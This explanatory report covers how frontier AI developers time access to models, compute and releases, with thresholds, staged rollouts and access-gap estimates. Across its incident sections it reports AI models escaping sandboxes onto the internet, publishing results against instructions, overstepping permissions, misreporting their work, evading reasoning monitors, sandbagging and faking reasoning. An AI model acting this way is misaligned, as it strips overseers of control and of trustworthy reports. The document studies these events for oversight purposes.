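# Developer control over the timing of access to frontier AI models and safety research resources

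## What developers control, and the stages of access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each company decides when people inside and outside the firm may use its models. Its own staff usually get access first, followed by outside testers, selected customers and the general public. Eventually the company withdraws the model and offers a newer one. It also decides how much compute (the computing power needed to train, run and study models) its safety researchers receive, and when.

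Two measures describe the resulting delays. The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its availability to a given outside group. The access gap is the difference between what a developer's staff and outsiders can use at a given moment. A three-month lag produces a larger gap when models are improving faster.

### From training to retirement

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Within external deployment, developers often decide separately when to release the model to outside testers, selected customers and the public.

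During training, a model exists as a series of checkpoints, which are versions saved during the run. The developer's researchers and automated systems work with these checkpoints, and the developer decides whether the run continues. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In July, the company's agents had broken out of a test and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Early evidence also suggested that the next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness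 Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, regardless of release plans. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff and systems use the model for practical work such as writing code. Researchers who run evaluations often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the released product's guardrails and are never made public, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explained. Developers can also withdraw a model from internal use, as OpenAI did with one unreleased model after several incidents. In one, the model published its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI restored staff access after improving its safeguards.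 No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, Transformer noted, and the public apparently learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

Company insiders also decide whether to widen access to a model. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends the safeguards that a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

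During outside testing, organisations called external evaluators test a developer's models or check its safety claims. Their testing window is the number of days they have with a model before its release. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked for several months on snapshots from different stages of GPT-4o's training before its launch in 2024. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may see. A redaction right is a contractual power to cut material from an evaluator's report before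 publication. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

One line of Anthropic models shows the later stages most clearly. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026), Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to around 200 organisations, many of them under Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. The article attributes the restriction to Anthropic's own tests, which had shown that the model had an unprecedented ability to find software vulnerabilities. This was a limited release, in which a chosen group of organisations gets access while everyone else waits. General release, when nearly anyone can start to buy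 or use a model, came on 9 June with Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic launched a second product that day, Claude Mythos 5, which MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) described as the same underlying model as Fable 5. The two differ in their safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors that limit what users can do. When a Fable 5 user asks about cybersecurity, chemistry or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Glasswing members get Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. The model therefore entered general and limited release on the same day, but customers outside Glasswing who needed its cyber capabilities still had to wait. Anthropic also decided how users would pay for the general release. Subscribers had Fable 5 in their plans until 22 June, and then had to buy usage credits until the company had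 enough capacity to put it back.

Developers also withdraw models in stages. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that is closed to new customers but keeps working for existing ones until its retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on the day its successors launched, and says it will retire Fable 5 no earlier than 9 June 2027, a year after launch. The company withdraws models because of their cost, which it says grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, a March 2024 model, partly because the model is interesting to study. It has also committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of retired models, so retirement ends outside access without destroying the model.

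### Using a model and studying it

People want access to frontier models either to use them or to study them. A security team that runs Mythos 5 over its own code wants to find vulnerabilities, and good answers are enough for that. A safety researcher may want to know why the model answers as it does, whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, or what it could do with its filters off. This research often requires access to the underlying model as well as the product, and sometimes to versions from the middle of training. Some forms of access therefore serve one purpose better than the other.

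| Form of access | What the holder can do | Main value for study |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window or programming interface | Send requests and read the answers, while the model stays on the developer's computers | Testing behaviour from outside |
| Visible reasoning | Read the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer | Checking how the model arrived at an answer |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on one's own examples | Finding out whether safeguards survive further training |
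| Safeguard-reduced version | Use the model with some or all safeguards removed | Measuring what the model can do at its most dangerous |
| Internal activations | Read the numbers that the model computes while it processes text | Looking for signs of deception or misuse that the text does not show |
| Weights | Copy, run and alter the model on one's own machines | Nearly any experiment, given enough compute |

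Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) caution in *Position Paper* against reading such a list as a single scale from closed to open. Activations, for instance, are very useful to a safety team, though a customer has little use for them. OpenAI's monitoring runs classifiers on activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces.

Product access can also mislead a researcher. Someone who tests Fable 5 on biology through the public interface may be measuring Opus 4.8 instead. At launch, Fable 5 also had an intervention that made it less useful when it detected an attempt to build a competing frontier model, and users were not told about it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A researcher whose experiments resemble a rival's development work could therefore record a weakness that the underlying model does not have. Access to a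 version with reduced safeguards removes this problem but gives more people a more dangerous tool, so developers limit it to vetted users and testers.

### Who waits, and where compute comes in

The public has to wait for general release and has no say in the date. Paying customers also wait, but can get access earlier if they pass vetting. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected members of its access tier for authorised security work (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The other members would get it over the following weeks and could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber until then.

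Rival firms want a new model to use and to compare with their own, and developers have a commercial reason to slow these firms down in particular. Fable 5 came with a classifier for detecting large-scale distillation, the training of a competing model on another model's answers. External evaluators need an agreement with the developer before they can begin testing. Academic researchers often have no such agreement and use whatever models are on general sale. Government agencies seek access for different reasons. Some want a model for their own work, and a few of these were among the first users of Mythos Preview. Others test models or regulate the companies.

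All of these groups need computing power as well as access to a model. A university team that held the weights of a frontier model but had no large computing cluster would struggle to run it at scale, and even more to retrain it. Without access to the model, a team with a cluster can study only older or weaker systems. OpenAI acknowledges this in its terms for Apollo. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it promises unreleased models and checkpoints "alongside the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing".

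In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and they have far more compute than a university lab, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to outsiders. But it suggests how much staff value access to these agents. The benefit they would lose is research uplift, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it.

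According to the same post, the median researcher's daily use of these agents in October cost $2,400 at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year per researcher, which an outside lab using the same tools would have to budget for.

Resources are scarce inside the company as well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended jobs in its research clusters that used frontier models and could run code or reach the internet, and assessed each job before letting it resume. Help Net Security reports that safety and alignment work had priority in the move to secured environments. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (computing power for running trained models) that it covers. A safety researcher at OpenAI in August 2026 could therefore have had permission to use a model but still had to wait for somewhere to run it.

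### GPT-2 in four sizes

Developers were already experimenting with release dates when models were far weaker. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI declined to release the full model, citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and published a version with 124 million parameters instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

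OpenAI admitted at the start that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first, and would give the AI community time to discuss the consequences. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) adds that the developer could learn from each smaller model before releasing a larger one, and that the public could get used to doubting what it read. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the unreleased full model. Cornell University examined how readers respond to its text, the Middlebury Institute explored how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin investigated how well statistical methods could detect its output.

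By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and in November it reported that its own was about 95% accurate. Middlebury's researchers had shown that they could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. Readers in Cornell's survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

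Early on, some researchers called the withholding of GPT-2 a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review wrote that August. The results could not settle the disagreement, because the absence of visible misuse was consistent both with the delay having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues could watch public forums, but they conceded that states and other skilled attackers were much harder to observe. The delay also depended on other developers' restraint. Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back large models, while one group of students published a near-copy of GPT-2, partly to show that it was possible. Larger models than GPT-2 had come out by November, but OpenAI still completed its release schedule to give the field a full test case.

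The experiment left open who should choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, since auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. A leak can cut a staged release short. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

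Each GPT-2 release was a file that anyone could download, so it became available to everyone at once and OpenAI could not take it back. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers and answers requests over the internet can admit users one at a time, give them different versions and cut any of them off. In June 2026, the month of Fable 5's general release, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported.

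## How a developer decides that a model may be released

The large developers have each published a policy on which capabilities would require stronger protection for a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies. Developers typically commit to testing models at set times and in ways that don't underestimate what the models can do. They also typically commit to halting development if a worrying capability appears before the protection against it is ready. They specify who oversees the process and how they will update the policy.

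### Thresholds and tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of capability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to advance AI research). A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and a Critical model to have them during development as well.

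OpenAI tracks a capability this way only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025, several abilities that worry safety researchers did not meet those criteria, including working autonomously for long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests (sandbagging), and undermining safeguards. OpenAI put these in a research category and began developing tests for them.

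Many of the tests resemble ordinary research work. To rate GPT-6.2 Astra on self-improvement, OpenAI gave it code and logs from failed experiments and asked it to find the cause. The model also had to write a small program that ran faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version. In later-stage tests, it tried to cut the time needed to train a small language model and to improve an existing model within fixed limits on time and compute. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold. These details come from its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

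### From research to release at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026, its models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Reviewers look at the safeguards as well as the model, because OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it concentrates on containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps before a model in training does. Monitors also follow the model's reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to catch when the model's written reasoning shows the intention to cheat, so OpenAI tests how easily it can monitor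 a model as well as what the model can do. A "Control Room" system can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable, with evidence for each step. The burden of proof is on the developer. A team can pass a threshold test by finding nothing alarming, but in a safety case it has to explain why its tests would have found the danger if it existed. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists initial guidelines for safety cases during training, covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

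Once a model reaches internal deployment, OpenAI employees can let it use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Containment is looser by design, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment (how far it acts as people intend) and on live monitoring. The monitors look for data leaks, attempts to get round restrictions, and sensitive information sent to unauthorised destinations.

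Internal use also tests a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. The company suspended access until it had built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The review before internal deployment had therefore passed a model with faults that appeared only in practical work.

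Even a model rated Critical can pass the review before external deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical for cybersecurity, on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The rating changed the safeguards OpenAI had to apply. Six days later, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

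### Who makes the judgement

OpenAI sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage rules and misuse investigations. After that, a model's persuasive ability could no longer delay its release under the framework.

A developer also has to interpret test results that conflict. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the new model at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular saw no gain over its predecessor. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. He can't prove this, but the system card reports more signs of evaluation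 awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Such underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be a serious problem for any system of thresholds, because a dangerous ability that doesn't show up in tests doesn't trigger the safeguards meant for it.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Under the November post's looser wording, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, which leaves open which decisions reach either body. In 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee with the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. It is not publicly known whether the committee used this power in any of the 2026 delays.

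OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in the European Union and California. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reviews it at least once a year, and the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes. The officials who apply the rules can therefore also ask to change them. This is useful because they are the first to learn that a test no longer works, but it also means that a rule can change just when it starts to hinder a release.

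### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and rebuilt the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

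The argument for such a condition is that if a developer stops alone with rivals close behind, the rivals carry on, and the developer gives up its position without making the most capable models any safer. But the condition makes a safety decision depend on the state of the race. When several companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even though this is when each has the strongest incentive to hurry.

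Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around "critical capability levels" (CCLs). When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. In the review, the company has to show how it has reduced risks to "manageable levels", according to the 2025 wording quoted on Winsome Marketing's blog. "Manageable" leaves about as much room for judgement as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", and in both cases the developer decides whether its own argument is good enough.

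### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within limits. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in tests it sometimes continued without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also described its actions inaccurately and showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, as Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

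Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and its reports to users. The trouble came partly from OpenAI's success in reducing "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A model that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to bypass those the user wanted to keep. OpenAI planned to investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

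The standard Jain described does not match any threshold in the 2025 framework, which covers biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities rather than overstepping instructions or misreporting work. OpenAI had already released a model at the highest cyber level, so the rating alone would not have prevented this one's release. OpenAI withheld it because of a judgement about alignment, and Jain did not say what score would have been good enough.

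In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026). OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

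OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it would not release the model's predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release also came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is mostly about better documents, cleaner code, test scores and lower prices. The best public evidence on safety is the system card, whose highlights compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the shelved predecessor.

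GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring its safeguards), and responded by adjusting what the model refuses to do.

OpenAI strengthened the protections around the model by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightening containment in training and testing. It also limited the version that refuses fewer cyber requests to a small group with separate approval. OpenAI says the tighter safeguards block some legitimate security work (TecAdmin, 2026).

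Little of this explains what OpenAI fixed. The company may have trained away the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have decided that better monitoring made the remaining ones acceptable. The published comparison doesn't show which. The omitted obstacles are particularly awkward because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report far more accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra did, but an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests to check.

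### The models that staff want to keep inside

A week after that release, on 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. The report drew on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some of them think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

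The sources described two technical problems, according to Infobae. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward in reinforcement learning, even when this means bypassing safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models now write out less of their reasoning, which researchers have relied on, and sometimes produce false reasoning to satisfy the people watching them.

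One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use. Another, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported, is to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that neither company had announced such a policy for its next generation of models, and distinguished the models under debate from the newly released GPT-6.2.

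An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold a model back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. It said it had delayed the pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) of a recent model to strengthen security.

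The two dozen sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show what share of the staff agrees with them. But OpenAI's system card supports part of what they say, since it reports that a released model got better at evading monitors. Senior people have voiced similar worries under their own names. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

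Anthropic's reply also shows that withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers but does much less about a model that acts on its own. Staff would keep using the model with access to code and company systems, and the Hugging Face break-in came from a developer's own test.

### Whether the frameworks bind

If written policies bind developers, the delays of 2026 should follow from them. Only some did.

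| Time in 2026 | What the developer held back | What prompted the delay | Role of a published capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI staff's access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use | None apparent |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra | Signs of Critical cyber capability | Direct |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Partial |
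| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model's escape onto the internet | None apparent |
| From late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on scope and honesty | None apparent |
| Not disclosed | Pretraining of an Anthropic model | Security work | Not disclosed |

The August pause on Astra is the best evidence that a framework can constrain a developer. The rule for Critical models applies during development, and OpenAI acted when it thought only that Astra might qualify. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI stopped internal activities with the model until they met stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting. OpenAI could have waited for a firmer result if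 it had treated the framework as publicity. But the model was on sale 27 days after the pause began, and OpenAI might have tightened security without any rule, since the break-in had happened only weeks earlier.

Most of the other delays followed an accident or a judgement by staff, but they still had consequences. OpenAI missed its planned October launch because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Fox Business, in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, that GPT-6 Astra had taken a while to get out because of a new safety standard. These delays show that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch without relying on a written threshold. But a company can abandon a voluntary practice, and it does not have to explain itself when it releases a doubtful model. Outsiders see the delayed releases but rarely learn about close calls that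 ended in approval, so the list of delays probably makes the process look stricter than it is.

In February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. It later delayed a training run anyway, so it was still willing to slow down, but outsiders no longer had a written promise to hold it to.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the process that worked well for GPT-6.1 Astra often failed in other cases.

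Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety bar, rather than wait for a fixed period. Her approach depends on being able to tell whether a model has met the bar. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By November, signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra suggested that verification was getting harder.

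## The months between internal use and public release

A developer's staff may already be using a model while the developer decides whether to release it. The longer this goes on, the further outsiders can fall behind. Late release is only one cause of this access gap. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists five. The post covers safety researchers, auditors, forecasters, grant-makers and others who try to make AI go well from outside the leading companies. It leaves aside the general public, rival developers and, for the most part, governments.

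### Five causes of an access gap

The author considers non-release the most serious cause. A developer may never offer its best model outside the company, or may offer it only to partners such as the military or hardware suppliers. In late June 2026, when Anthropic had withdrawn its Mythos-class models, the public could not buy the strongest models. The author expected models of that level to reach the public within weeks, but gave a chance of perhaps 10% that they would be the last generation on wide sale. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so that generation was not the last. It is too early to check the author's longer-range guess that developers will probably not sell AI systems that outperform human AI researchers until they have built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

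Before Mythos, successive models were so similar that outsiders lost little by waiting a few weeks for a release. The author expects public models to run three to six months behind the best internal ones, and thinks the lags will grow as governments become more involved and models need more vetting. Developers also want revenue and can speed up their own tests, which could shorten the lags, but the author expects these pressures to be weaker.

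The third cause is safeguards that restrict customers but not staff. The author thought these would matter little, partly because a developer worried about rogue employees or misaligned models may restrict its staff too. Several commenters replied that safeguards were already blocking their research.

Cost and rate limits can also keep outsiders behind after a model goes on general sale. The author expects prices to rise as models need more chips for training and for answering requests. The author suggests that philanthropists could pay for access if developers sold it without a markup, and could protect themselves against rising prices by investing in computing. But the companies may already use far more compute than outsiders do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the companies' use of compute for their own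 AI at "like 10,000x" that of the public. This is a loose remark rather than a measurement, but even a 100-fold difference would leave outsiders behind on the day a model came out.

The last cause is elicitation, the methods used to get the best performance from a model, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and software that gives the model tools and organises its work. A developer's staff use these methods to improve a model at their own tasks, such as coding, so an outsider who works on policy or conceptual questions may get less from the same model. The author doubts that access to the developer's methods would help such outsiders much, and suggests that they write tests and training tasks in their own fields for developers to train models on.

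These causes can add up. A customer who gets a model after three months, with filters and a low usage limit, is effectively more than three months behind. One commenter warned that a gap could also open within a company if it restricted its best model to fewer and fewer employees. Even a safety researcher at the leading developer might then have to wait for access.

### What a lag costs

The LessWrong post measures the cost of a lag in research uplift. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best internal model at time T, and let d be the lag. Outsiders at time T are using the model that was the best one d months earlier, which gives them an uplift of U(T−d). Their disadvantage is the ratio of the two:

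U(T) / U(T−d)

If the ratio is 2, insiders finish in one month what equally skilled outsiders finish in two.

Suppose that uplift doubles every four months. Then U(T) = U(0) × 2^(T/4), where T is in months, and the ratio simplifies to 2^(d/4). A three-month lag reduces outsiders' uplift by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, and a six-month lag reduces it by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The ratio does not depend on T, so under steady doubling the same lag reduces uplift by the same factor every year.

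Even if a developer keeps its release lag constant, outsiders fall further behind when uplift doubles faster, because more doublings fit into the lag. If uplift doubled every two months, a three-month lag would leave outsiders behind by a factor of 2.8, and a six-month lag by a factor of 8. If it doubled every month, the factors would be 8 and 64.

The post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI could automate AI research. The uplift figures in the table below come from the post, and the disadvantage is the ratio between them.

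| Date in the forecast | Insiders' uplift | Uplift at a 3-month lag | Disadvantage | Uplift at a 6-month lag | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x (uncertain) | 1.4 | 1.5x (uncertain) | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 189 |

The first row marks when AI can take over coding, and the last marks superintelligence. Between the two, in February 2029, the forecast has insiders doing research 84 times faster than they would without AI. Outsiders work 9 times faster if their access lags by three months and 3.3 times faster if it lags by six. The speedup from AI takes about two months to double in the autumn of 2028 and about three weeks by the following spring.

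These are forecasts, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because they describe software research and development, while many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less. For example, if the February 2029 figures apply to only half of an outsider's work, and the other half, such as interviewing people or waiting for a committee, does not speed up, an 84x model would make the whole job 1.98 times faster and a 9x model would make it 1.8 times faster. The three-month lag would then make this person's job take about 10% longer, whereas a job that the model could speed up entirely would take about 9 times as long.

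The formula also limits how large the disadvantage can be today. As long as older models don't slow their users down, the disadvantage can't exceed the insiders' own uplift, because outsiders could always work without AI. If uplift is around 2, outsiders can be at most a factor of 2 behind, however long they wait. The large numbers all depend on uplift growing far beyond its present level, so its present level and rate of growth matter a lot.

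### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR's evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, and internal figures on how efficiently it trains and runs its models. They also saw headcounts, the volume of code that staff produced, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which teams estimated their own uplift. METR interviewed key staff about 15 times, and the two organizations agreed beforehand to exclude particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators could not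 try the unreleased models and did not ask to.

METR knew the main unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The article describes all three as unreleased, so Model 2 was still unavailable to the public at least three months after its training ended. That fits the lower end of the LessWrong post's estimate, although the end of training is an imperfect starting point for measuring a release lag. METR's assessment also drew on a better starting point, the date when a model became available to most Anthropic employees.

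The assessment's best-known figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, outsiders who wait three months miss as much benchmark progress as they previously would have in almost six.

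Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given because METR included newer internal models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the usual rate of progress. The internal scores make that much harder to believe. Outsiders were therefore late to learn about the acceleration as well as to get the models.

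The 1.9 estimate is shaky. Its confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or method. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look faster. Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded, partly from non-public evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

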